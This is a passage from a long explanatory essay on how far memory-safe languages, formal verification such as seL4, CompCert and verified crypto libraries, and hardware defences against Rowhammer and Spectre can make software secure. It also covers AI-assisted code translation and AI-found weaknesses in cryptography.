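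### The other 30%

The often-quoted figure that memory errors cause 70% of serious vulnerabilities comes from large C and C++ programs, including Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. The share would be far lower for an online shop written in Java, and in Android it has fallen below 20%.

Linux developers disagree about how much the 70% matters. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, thinks Rust would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replies that Rust fixes "a few easy bugs" and leaves the logic errors. Kroah-Hartman is counting vulnerabilities, and Linux fixes about 13 a day, most of them small mistakes in C. But Botmonster Tech notes that the kernel flaws that recently made headlines were logic errors.

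Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, provides an unusually good view of the flaws that remain. In 2025 its maker, Canonical, began replacing the system's basic commands, such as those for sorting text and changing file permissions, with Rust versions. The GNU project had written the originals in C. Canonical also paid the security firm Zellic to examine the new code. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues, 44 of which received official vulnerability numbers. Seven of the 73 in the first round were critical, according to Coopersmith (2026), and none was a memory-safety flaw.

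The largest group were races. A program checks a file by name and then acts on the same name, and in between an attacker swaps the file for a link to something else. If the program has administrator rights, it may overwrite a file that the attacker has no permission to change. Rust prevents two parts of a program from changing the same memory at once, but it can't control what other programs do to the disk. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that this mistake is in some ways easier to make in Rust than in C, because Rust's most convenient functions look the file up by name each time. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) notes that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the C versions of the copy, move and delete commands because of these races. Ubuntu 26.10 replaced them.

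Other issues were logic errors. One command refused to change permissions on the whole disk if the user wrote the path as `/`, but not if the user wrote the same path another way. Another command stopped every program it could reach when given `kill -1`, which GNU treats as an incomplete command.

Each of these has a remedy. A program can open a file once and keep hold of it, so that swapping the name has no effect, and a library could offer only that method. Access-control mistakes are harder to remedy. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes the number in a web address from 1001 to 1002 and sees somebody else's invoice. The shop's program is memory-safe and its query is parameterised, but it fails to enforce the rule that customers may see only their own invoices, and that rule isn't built into any compiler. The shop could send every request through one layer that adds the customer's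 identity to the query, which is Anderson's reference monitor on a small scale, but somebody still has to specify who owns what.

The claim that no single mechanism covers the 30% therefore holds for programming languages and libraries, which remove one family of mistakes at a time. Formal verification is the exception in principle, because it also rules out every logic error that would break the specification.

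### Rewriting what already exists

Rewriting is slow and can bring back old mistakes. The worst flaw in Ubuntu's new commands let an attacker run code as administrator, because the program looked up a user's name after entering a folder that the attacker might control. The GNU version looked the name up first. GNU's programmers had decades to learn such things, and a newcomer who copies a program's behavior can easily miss the reason for the order of its steps. But corrode also lists buffer overflows and similar errors that GNU fixed in its C versions of these commands between 2021 and 2026. The audit found no such errors in the Rust version, although that doesn't prove there are none.

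Until recently the labour alone ruled out rewriting most software. Microsoft took about six months to rewrite 154,000 lines of C++ text-display code in Rust. At that pace, rewriting the 31 million lines of Linux would take about a century. Mozilla wrote in 2026 that it still could not stop everything to rewrite decades of C++.

AI has made it faster to rewrite a program in another language. In 2026 AI agents moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management largely to the programmer. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At that rate, translating Linux would take less than two years, but Bun had tests that the agents could use to detect when they had broken something. Many Linux drivers are harder to test because they control devices that testers don't have.

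Translating C into Rust does not necessarily make it safe either. Ordinary converters follow the C so literally that they keep its unsafe constructs, according to the Russian trade report *Автоматическая система помогает переводить Linux с Си на Rust* (Открытые системы, 2026). The resulting Rust compiles but has many of the old flaws. Canonical is funding doctoral research at the University of Bristol on automatic translation that avoids this problem, initially for Ubuntu's security tools (Daws, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*, 2026).

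Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran as fast as the original and that the work still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing feeds the same inputs to both versions and reports any difference in their behavior. This suits an image reader, which takes a file and produces a picture, but it would help much less with Ubuntu's file commands, where the races depend on what another program does at the same moment.

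Such a comparison also covers only the inputs the fuzzer tries. Runtime Verification, a company that has been translating pieces of the Linux kernel, also converts the Rust code into a form that the proof checker Lean can process and proves that the flaw class is absent for every input. Neither the comparison nor the proof would catch a logic error that the translator faithfully copied from the original.

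## 2009 to 2025: software proved correct, and where it still failed

The verification projects of the 1970s and 1980s either proved only a system's design correct or stopped partway through its code. In July 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished the first machine-checked proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes how they did it.

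Their kernel, seL4, is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the jobs that need full control of the hardware. It keeps programs out of each other's memory, passes messages between them and shares out the processor's time. Device drivers, which Linux mostly runs inside its kernel, run as ordinary programs on seL4. A program can use something only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token like those in CHERI but enforced by the kernel instead of the processor. The kernel consists of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which programmers write as individual processor instructions.

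### Matching the code to a specification

The abstract specification of seL4 is 4,900 lines of formal logic. It describes the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel achieves it. The team then proved refinement, which means the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow.

For example, a specification can treat the programs waiting for a turn on the processor simply as a set. The C code might keep them as a chain of records in memory, where each record stores the addresses of the next and the previous one. A refinement proof would go roughly like this.

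1. Define when the memory matches the specification. Here, following the addresses from the first record must lead to every program in the set exactly once, and to nothing else.
2. Pick one operation, such as adding a program, and assume that the two match before it starts.
3. Work out what the C code does to the memory. It fills in the new record and changes the addresses in its neighbours.
4. Show that the specification allows a corresponding step, and that the two match again afterwards.
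5. Do the same for every other operation and every possible input.

If the kernel's state matches its specification at startup, and every operation preserves the match, the two will always match. The proof allows for user programs making any request in any order, so it covers hostile programs as well as buggy ones.

Step 4 takes most of the work. Removing a record from the chain is safe only if all the backward addresses are right, so the team has to prove that no kernel operation leaves one wrong. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 such facts, called invariants. They split the proof into two parts, first proving that a detailed design, which they had tried out as a working prototype, refines the abstract specification, and then that the C code refines the design. The first part took eight person-years, 80% of it on invariants, and the second took less than three.

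The result rules out buffer overflows, crashes, endless loops and any other departure of the C code from the specification. Testing and student projects had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main work on this stage of the proof began, and the proof exposed another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, and some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

### Secrets and compilers

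Correct code can still be insecure if the specification lets one program read another's memory. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might say their proof guarantees that the code has the same bugs as the specification. The team therefore then proved security properties of the specification itself, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. One is integrity, meaning a program can change only what its capabilities allow. Refinement automatically carries this property down to the C code, so the proof took only about seven person-months.

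Confidentiality was harder, because refinement does not always preserve it. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to run either of two waiting programs next. Code that picks one when a secret bit is 1 and the other when it is 0 obeys the specification but reveals the bit to anyone who can see the order. The team had to remove such choices from the specification, which took 18.5 person-months, and adjust the scheduler, which took about two more. The confidentiality proofs took another 20.

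The team also checked the output of the compiler, which Ken Thompson had shown could hide a back door. An automatic tool proves that the finished machine code behaves like the C code. If the output passes, it doesn't matter who wrote the compiler, or how. The team found no compiler flaws this way, only small differences between how it and the compiler interpreted C. It first did this for ARM processors. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on the blog of seL4's co-designer Gernot Heiser, reports the same result for a 64-bit RISC-V processor.

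### Why nobody has to trust the proof

The 2009 proof was about 200,000 lines long, and by 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. A proof checker checked them, so people did not have to read them.

A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, just as finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes longer than confirming that 89 × 97 does. The team used Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them. Only a small core of Isabelle can declare a statement to be a theorem, and it does so only by applying simple rules of logic. The rest of the program, including the tools that search for the next step, can suggest anything. A faulty suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false theorem unless the core is faulty too. People therefore have good reason to accept a proof that passes the check, even if an AI model or someone they don't trust wrote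 it.

People still have to read what the theorem states and what it takes for granted. The step from C to machine code also depends on larger automatic tools, which give somewhat less assurance than Isabelle's core. The project lists the rest of its trusted computing base in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on ARM.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, loads the kernel properly and leaves it in the right starting state.
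- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations.
- Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is running. The team proved the conditions that it thinks this requires, but the checker can't tell whether it missed one.
- No device overwrites the kernel by writing to memory directly. Drivers for devices that can do this need proofs of their own.
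- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

The project acknowledges that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. Processors turned out to leak a great deal of information that way. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the confidentiality proof also requires the owner to switch off direct memory access and interrupts from devices, and to fix in advance which parts of the system may communicate.

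This list is long but much shorter than the code it replaces. An attacker has to find a mistake in one of these places to break into the kernel.

### A helicopter under attack

DARPA tested whether such proofs help against real attackers. Its programme on high-assurance military systems, HACMS, worked with a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. *The HACMS program* assumes that attackers have the complete design and all the source code but no physical access, and that the hardware is correct.

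In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher reports that a red team, professionals who test systems by trying to break into them, assessed the vehicles at the beginning. In 2013 the team got far enough into the original helicopter that they could have crashed it or sent it elsewhere. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer on seL4. They left much of the software unproved, including whole copies of Linux, but ran it in virtual machines (simulated computers) that seL4 kept apart. According to AcaWiki's *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, attackers in a later test started with full administrator rights on part of the system and had six weeks, but failed to break out of that part or disturb the flight.

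*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the final demonstration, a flight near Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. They took over some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

The attackers succeeded only in the unproved Linux systems. By itself, like any tiger team's failure, this is mostly evidence about one team over six weeks. The proof adds a reason to think that a better team would also have failed, at least with remote attacks on the kernel. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the proof, because the engineers had also divided the software into separate compartments, which the original helicopter lacked, and DARPA did not test the same compartments on an unproved kernel.

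### Random programs against a proved compiler

A study of compilers did include such a comparison. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program requires. Donaldson counts about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining the languages it reads and writes, and 32,000 lines of proof.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared the answers. A compiler whose version gave a different answer from the others had almost certainly made a mistake. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs,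 including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading free compilers.

CompCert had bugs too. Some made it produce wrong code, but these were in the front end, which reads and simplifies the C program and was not yet covered by the proof. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not exist. The assembler, which runs next, rejected it, so the build failed instead of producing a program that silently misbehaved.

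The researchers then spent about six processor-years testing the version of CompCert under development in early 2011, and Csmith found no program that the compiler translated wrongly. No other compiler they had tested achieved this. In all the others, they had found errors in the middle stage, which rewrites programs to run faster and is covered by CompCert's proof. This is probably the best evidence that proofs remove flaws from real software, because the same people using the same search kept finding errors in compilers without proofs.

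### Three proved distributed systems

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues asked the same question about distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network and must stay consistent when some fail. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they reviewed and tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong answers.

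None of the bugs was in the proved protocols, the rules the computers follow to reach agreement. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one system, a duplicated network packet could make the data inconsistent, because the proof assumed that each packet arrives only once. Three bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools, one of which could report an incorrect program as verified if somebody interrupted it.

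Because the bugs were concentrated at the edges, Fonseca's team could build a tool that tests only those parts, and it detected 13 of the 16. A proof therefore also makes testing more efficient by narrowing where testers need to look. The three systems were research prototypes, and a product with more users might have exposed the flaws in its shim sooner.

### Cryptography with a "verified" label

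According to *AI + Formal Verification*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended AI-assisted proofs in his 18 May 2026 post *A shallow dive into formal verification*. A summary on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC lists his examples of how proved software fails, including the kind of compiler bug found in CompCert and two failures in recent cryptographic code. One was in libcrux, a Rust library from the company Cryspen, which had proved parts of it correct.

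In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux, given the same starting value, produced different keys and signatures on different computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) traces the fault to substitute code that libcrux used on processors without a particular instruction. This code passed the wrong arguments and corrupted the results, and no proof covered it. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Cryspen's chief scientist, Bhargavan, took the blame and explained that the substitute code never ran in his tests because all his test machines had the instruction.

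Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, found more flaws in early 2026. In one, a proved decryption function correctly returned an error for a damaged message, but the unproved code around it ignored the error and crashed. This appears to be the other failure that Buterin mentions. In another, the message counter in a related library, hpke-rs, was too small, so after 4.3 billion messages it would return to zero and reuse numbers that the encryption must never use twice.

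Bhargavan replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) described three errors in the specifications and proofs. The simplest was in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again, by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by 2^*d* and rounding to the nearest whole number. A standard way to round is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder, so the specification should have added 2^(*d*−1). It added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs to the reverse operation. If *d* is 10, zero expands to

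(0 × 3,329 + 1,664) / 1,024 = 1.625,

which becomes 1 instead of 0.

The code that people ran was right. A complete proof would probably have failed, because the code and the specification disagreed, and the failure would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues instead that a complete proof would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. Cryspen had told the proof system to accept that step without a proof. Another error was a lemma, or intermediate theorem, that numbers from 0 to 4,095 all fit into a single bit. By default, the build process accepted slow proofs such as this one without checking them, although the documentation listed the module as fully verified.

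*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) collects 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which was by then in an open quarrel with Cryspen, but the errors are in public code that anyone can inspect. He also found the same types of failure in Amazon's partly verified library, though Amazon handled them differently, for instance in how it documented and ran its proofs.

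| Software | Flaws in unproved code or tools | Wrong specifications or proofs | Proved code that broke its specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Several, mostly in the front end | One missing limit | None found |
| Three distributed systems | 13 | 3 | None found |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | None found |

The table has no column for false assumptions because they usually show up as bugs in unproved code, like the duplicated packet. The empty final column is impressive, but it also reflects how little of each system had a proof. Far more of the code in HACL*, an older library, has a proof. Bhargavan reports that its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from proved code and added 1,800 lines of unproved C. Over nine years, the developers found mistakes in the specifications twice, and users found bugs in the unproved C more often than that.

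### Does an unhackable operating system already exist?

Admirers of seL4 sometimes say it shows that software can be made safe, because the helicopter withstood its attackers, the proofs exclude every coding error, and the definitions of integrity and confidentiality are short enough for people to review. The last point is a good answer to worries about wrong specifications, which are most dangerous when they are too long for anyone to read.

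The claim is nearly true of the kernel. If the project's listed assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel violate its specification, so it is safe in the strict sense. But the proofs cover only particular versions for particular processors, and in 2014 the version for the Intel chips found in most laptops still had no proof.

seL4 is also only one part of what people usually call an operating system. It has no file system, web browser or password screen, and most of its drivers run as separate programs. If an email program on seL4 has a flaw, an attacker can still use it to read the owner's email. The proof guarantees only that the attacker can't use the kernel to reach programs that the email program has no right to touch. Whether that is enough depends on who assigned the capabilities and how carefully.

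### What would it cost to prove Linux?

Bringing Linux to the same standard would cost $16 billion, by one rough estimate. That assumes 40 million lines of code at $400 a line, Heiser's rounded-up figure for seL4 in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). Other counts give Linux 31 million lines, which would bring the total to about $12 billion.

The $400 comes from real accounts. Klein and colleagues spent 2.2 person-years on writing the kernel and 20.5 on the proof, which works out at $362 a line, or roughly $139,000 per person-year. This leaves out the security proofs, which cost another $78 a line. But nine of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and methods that others can reuse. Klein and colleagues thought that a similar kernel would take eight person-years in all, or $127 a line. By comparison, the industry's rule of thumb for certifying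 a product at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, the successor to the Orange Book, was $1,000 a line, without any proof about the code. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the later one called "an embarrassing typo".)

The estimate changes enormously with the assumption about how effort grows:

| Assumption | Cost for 40 million lines |
|---|---|
| $400 a line, as in the rough estimate | $16 billion |
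| $127 a line, as for a second kernel | $5 billion |
| 0.6 person-years of proof per 1,000 lines, as for a small file system | $3 billion |
| Effort grows with the square of the size | $23 trillion |

The last row follows Heiser's remark that, in his experience, effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. Linux is about 4,600 times as long as seL4, so it would take about 21 million times the effort. Multiplying that by the $1.1 million cost of a second kernel gives $23 trillion.

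That figure is almost certainly too high, because it assumes Linux would need one indivisible proof. According to Donaldson, the study behind the square law compared the length of proofs with the length of the statements they prove, not with the length of the code. If engineers could divide Linux into 4,600 parts with short, stable specifications, the work would grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code. Much of Linux consists of drivers, and a network card driver has little to do with a sound chip driver, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on each other.

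The cost per line could also be much higher for Linux than for seL4. The team designed seL4 to be proved correct and avoided C features that make proofs harder, such as `goto` and calls through stored function addresses. Linux relies on both, so engineers would have to rewrite much of it or extend the method. The seL4 proof also covers a kernel running on one processor core, while Linux runs on many at once, which makes proofs much harder. Linux has no abstract specification either, so someone would have to decide what every part is supposed to do, including behaviour that programs rely on by accident.

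Linux also changes every day. On seL4, a new request that combined existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. But adding a new type of capability, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year of further proof work, 17% of the original effort, because it broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis warned in 1979 that changes to programs would defeat efforts to prove them correct. The seL4 team kept its proof up to date, but it had specialists and a kernel that changed far less than Linux does.

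Other methods could reduce the effort of proving software correct. The file system in the table was written in Cogent, a language whose compiler generates C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program, so people have to prove only the higher-level program correct. This took less than half the effort per line that seL4 did. But that result comes from two functions totaling only 500 lines, and small proofs are easier. All these figures are also for proofs written by people.

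The helicopter's engineers avoided the problem by leaving Linux unproved and confining it. Buterin similarly recommends proving a small core correct and running everything else in sandboxes with few permissions. This approach costs millions of dollars rather than billions, but it protects only what lies outside the sandbox. Little Bird's flight controls were safe from the camera's software, but if the camera had taken secret photographs, an attacker who took over its copy of Linux could have read them.

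## 2014 to 2026: hardware, physical access and cryptography

A proof like seL4's holds only if the processor and memory behave as the formal model describes. Proofs about systems that use encryption also depend on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Since 2014, researchers have been finding chips that violate the first condition, and in 2026 AI models began to weaken the second.

### Bits that flip in someone else's memory

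Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge. The charges leak, so the chip refreshes each row of cells every 32 or 64 milliseconds. It has to open a whole row to read any part of it, which slightly disturbs the charges in neighbouring rows. In 2014 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that a program could open a row so often between refreshes that bits in neighbouring rows flipped, an effect called Rowhammer.

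Processors check each memory access, but this doesn't stop Rowhammer because the attacker's program opens only rows it is allowed to use. In 2015 Google researchers used Rowhammer to take control of a Linux laptop by flipping bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use. seL4 depends on the same kind of table, so a well-placed flip could give one program access to another's memory even though the kernel's code is correct. CHERI's limits on pointers are also stored in memory cells that are vulnerable to Rowhammer.

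Memory makers have since packed the cells closer together, which makes them easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in one generation of memory to 10,000 in the next, and to 4,800 in a low-power type. Each opening takes about 45 nanoseconds, so a program can make about 700,000 in 32 milliseconds, enough to hammer five rows at the oldest threshold and nearly 150 at the lowest.

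The makers' main defence was a tracker inside the chip that looks for rows a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a few rows, and in 2020 researchers got past it by also opening many decoy rows. The next generation of memory, DDR5, had a better tracker. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes how Google engineers and ETH Zurich researchers got past it with an attack named Phoenix. According to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), Phoenix flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 chips tested and could take over a computer in as little as 109 seconds. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack on the test machines.

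A counter for every row would be much harder to evade. *PVAC* (2026) explains that bits flip only after a neighbouring row has been opened a certain number of times, so a chip that counts every opening and refreshes the neighbours before that number is reached prevents all flips. The DDR5 standard added such counters in April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026). When a count gets too high, the chip signals the processor that it needs time for repairs, and *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that each repair stops all traffic on that memory channel for 350 nanoseconds.

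Counters could make memory safe against Rowhammer in the strict sense, provided the maker has correctly measured the limit for the weakest row in the chip. But they are optional in DDR5, and in 2025 Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used them. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences rarely spread if their slowdown exceeds 10%. *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) puts the counters' average slowdown close to that, at 8.4%, even when nobody is attacking.

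### Graphics processors and error correction

*GPUHammer* extended Rowhammer to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Cloud companies can let several customers take turns on one GPU, relying on the system to keep their data apart. On an NVIDIA A6000 card, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped eight bits across the four memory banks they attacked. A single flip in the right place cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. These models consist of millions of stored numbers, and in a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

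NVIDIA advised owners to switch on error-correcting memory, which stores a few check bits with each block of data, probably 16 bytes. The check bits let the card repair one flipped bit in a block and detect two. This works well as long as flips are rare. If *f* flips land at random among *B* blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

*f*² / 2*B*.

For the eight flips in 2025, that comes to about one in a million. In 2026 Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*) found a way to hammer the important rows harder and flipped about 94,000 bits in four banks of an A5000 card. Those banks hold 16.8 million blocks, so the formula predicts about 265 double flips. The researchers found 306, along with two triple flips, which error correction can mistake for single flips and repair wrongly.

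With error correction on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. A cloud provider may need 20 minutes to recover from each crash, and after nine such errors in one bank the card reports itself as defective. The researchers also gained full control of the computer, partly because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error it can't fix. NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026, four months after the researchers reported the attack, according to CyberInsider (2026). Guidance can't change the memory on cards already sold, so GPU Rowhammer is harder to use but still possible.

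### Secrets in the timing

In January 2018 several teams disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two ways to steal secrets through speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker's program can time its own reads to learn what the processor fetched, and sometimes work out the secret from that.

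Meltdown disproved the assumption that ordinary programs can't read the kernel's memory. On most Intel processors of the time, an instruction running early could use forbidden data before the permission check took effect. Operating system makers responded by hiding nearly all of the kernel's memory from the processor while ordinary programs ran, which slowed computers somewhat. Intel corrected the check in later processors, which eliminated Meltdown. Researchers soon found related attacks that leaked data from other parts of the chip, and each needed its own fix.

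Spectre showed that a program can check its input and still act on bad input. A program may read an item from a list only if the requested position is inside the list, but the processor may guess that the check will succeed and read past the end before the check finishes. This can happen even if the program is correct, whether it is written in Rust or has a complete proof. Compilers can now insert instructions that stop the guessing in risky places, and browsers keep websites in separate processes so that there is less to steal. These measures make Spectre harder to use, but nobody has eliminated it, because guessing gives modern processors much of their speed. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich bypassed protections that Intel had built into its chips against one form of Spectre.

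The designers of seL4 tried to block a wider range of timing leaks. Operating systems already divide memory between programs, and in 2019 Gernot Heiser and colleagues proposed *time protection*, which also divides up the parts of the chip that affect how fast programs run.

1. The kernel gives each group of programs its own share of the large cache.
2. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache too.
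3. The kernel can't divide the small caches and the circuits that make the guesses, so it clears them whenever it switches from one group to another.
4. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which could itself reveal something. If it takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, the kernel always waits the full 50.

The slowdown was small, but the kernel could not clear everything on the Intel and Arm processors the group tested, because the chips had no instruction for it. Heiser's group and ETH Zurich later added one to an open-source RISC-V processor, which closed the leaks they measured. A proof of time protection would have to show that the kernel divides or clears every part of the chip that influences timing, but it would not have to predict how long anything takes. Such a proof requires a complete list of those parts, which makers of commercial processors don't publish. Time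 protection also leaves some leaks open, for instance between programs on different cores that compete for the same connection to memory.

### Consoles, phones and "never broken"

Some people expect hardware to become safe sooner than software, and they point to devices that have withstood attacks by their own owners, who can open the case and solder wires to the circuit board. By popular account, nobody has publicly broken the security of the Xbox Series X, on sale since 2020, or of the recent iPhones mentioned earlier. However, attackers have broken the security of similar devices.

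| Device | What outsiders published |
|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | In 2018, a flaw in the permanent start-up code, which Nintendo could correct only in consoles it had yet to make |
| iPhones from the 4S to the X | In 2019, a flaw of the same kind, which Apple could correct only in newer models |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | In 2024, a way past its innermost software defence, on consoles still running early system versions |
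| Xbox One (2013) | In 2026, a way to run any code on the original model by briefly disturbing the chip's power supply |
| Xbox Series X (2020) | In 2024, control of the part of the system that runs apps, though not the part that runs games |

The Series X's record is therefore not quite clean, although nobody appears to have published a way to run pirated games or another operating system on it. The iPhones' record is worse. In March 2026 Google's researchers described two collections of exploits, Coruna and DarkSword, that took over iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1 and iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Neither was a jailbreak that owners could use, but attackers had been using Coruna since at least early 2025, while the same phones were reputed to be unbroken.

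The Xbox One lasted more than 12 years before the 2026 attack. Tony Chen, one of its security engineers, explained in a 2019 talk that Microsoft wanted physical attacks to cost an owner more than about ten games. The design has met that standard, because the 2026 attack takes expert work on each console. But until that attack, the console's record was equally consistent with its being safe and with its only being expensive to attack. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a special mode for a small fee, so many hobbyists had little reason to attack it.

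Expert inspection can miss a flaw for years. In 2024 a French researcher recovered secret keys from YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in, by measuring the electromagnetic signals from their chips. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications at the highest levels of the Common Criteria. Owners could not update the chip, so the only complete fix was to replace the device.

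A better argument for phones is that they encrypt data moving between chips, so a thief who taps the wires cannot read it. Intel and AMD offer similar encryption for servers, but in 2025 university researchers defeated it with a circuit that cost about $50 and fitted between the processor and its memory. The companies replied that their protection did not cover physical attacks. Phones are harder to tap because the memory usually sits on top of the processor, but the case shows how much a claim about hardware security depends on what it assumes an attacker can do.

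### What AI changes, and why chips are slow to replace

An executive at PQShield, which sells cryptographic security products, argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that AI helps less with hardware than with software. Language models are good at connecting distant parts of a large program. Attacks that read secrets from a chip's power consumption depend on careful measurements and statistics, which specialists already automate, so he expects AI to speed up their work only incrementally. His company benefits if customers believe this, but the argument is plausible for attacks that need laboratory equipment.

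It is weaker for Rowhammer and Spectre, which attackers carry out entirely in software. Much of the work behind *GPUThor* consisted of running small programs, timing them and inferring how the card handled memory, and an AI agent with access to the card could repeat that cycle on its own. Defenders have also started to use AI. *ARTA* proposes a Rowhammer defence in which a system trained by trial and error decides when to slow memory traffic. Chip makers also have an advantage over outsiders because they can use models to search a processor's design for flaws before manufacturing it.

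Once a flaw is in the chips, finding it faster does little for the defender. Software makers can send a patch to most phones within weeks, but a new memory design has to be standardized, manufactured and bought. *From Fleet to Lab* predicts that DDR5 modules will remain in use for perhaps another decade. If owners replace a tenth of their machines each year, half the machines will still have the old chips five years after the corrected ones go on sale. Until they replace the old chips, owners depend on workarounds that reduce performance, such as refreshing the memory more often.

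### The mathematics underneath

Cryptographic proofs usually show that anyone who can read the messages without the key can also solve a particular mathematical problem, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a larger number, as in the earlier example of 8,633, but with numbers hundreds of digits long. Confidence in RSA comes from decades of failed attempts to break it, the same kind of evidence a tiger team provides. Cryspen's proofs have the same limit, because they show that its code computes ML-KEM correctly but not that ML-KEM is hard to break.

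Such assumptions can fail without any change to the software. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* recounts that in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for factoring large numbers efficiently on a quantum computer. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to do this, but governments and companies have begun to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems.

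AI models then began to test these assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. The work took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The model also sped up an attack on AES-128, the most common kind of encryption for stored data, but only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. Neither result affected systems in use.

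The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running it on a weaker version and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A small speed-up to an impractical attack is harder to confirm, because even a machine-checked proof needs an expert to read the theorem. Green also thought the timing fortunate, because the world is choosing new cryptographic methods anyway and can find out now which of them are weak (quoted in Willison, 2026).

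### The warning of December 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published another AI-found result, a theoretical quantum attack on certain lattice problems, the family on which the main post-quantum standards rest. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It referred to private disclosures by AI companies about methods already in use. On the same day the NSA and two other government offices announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

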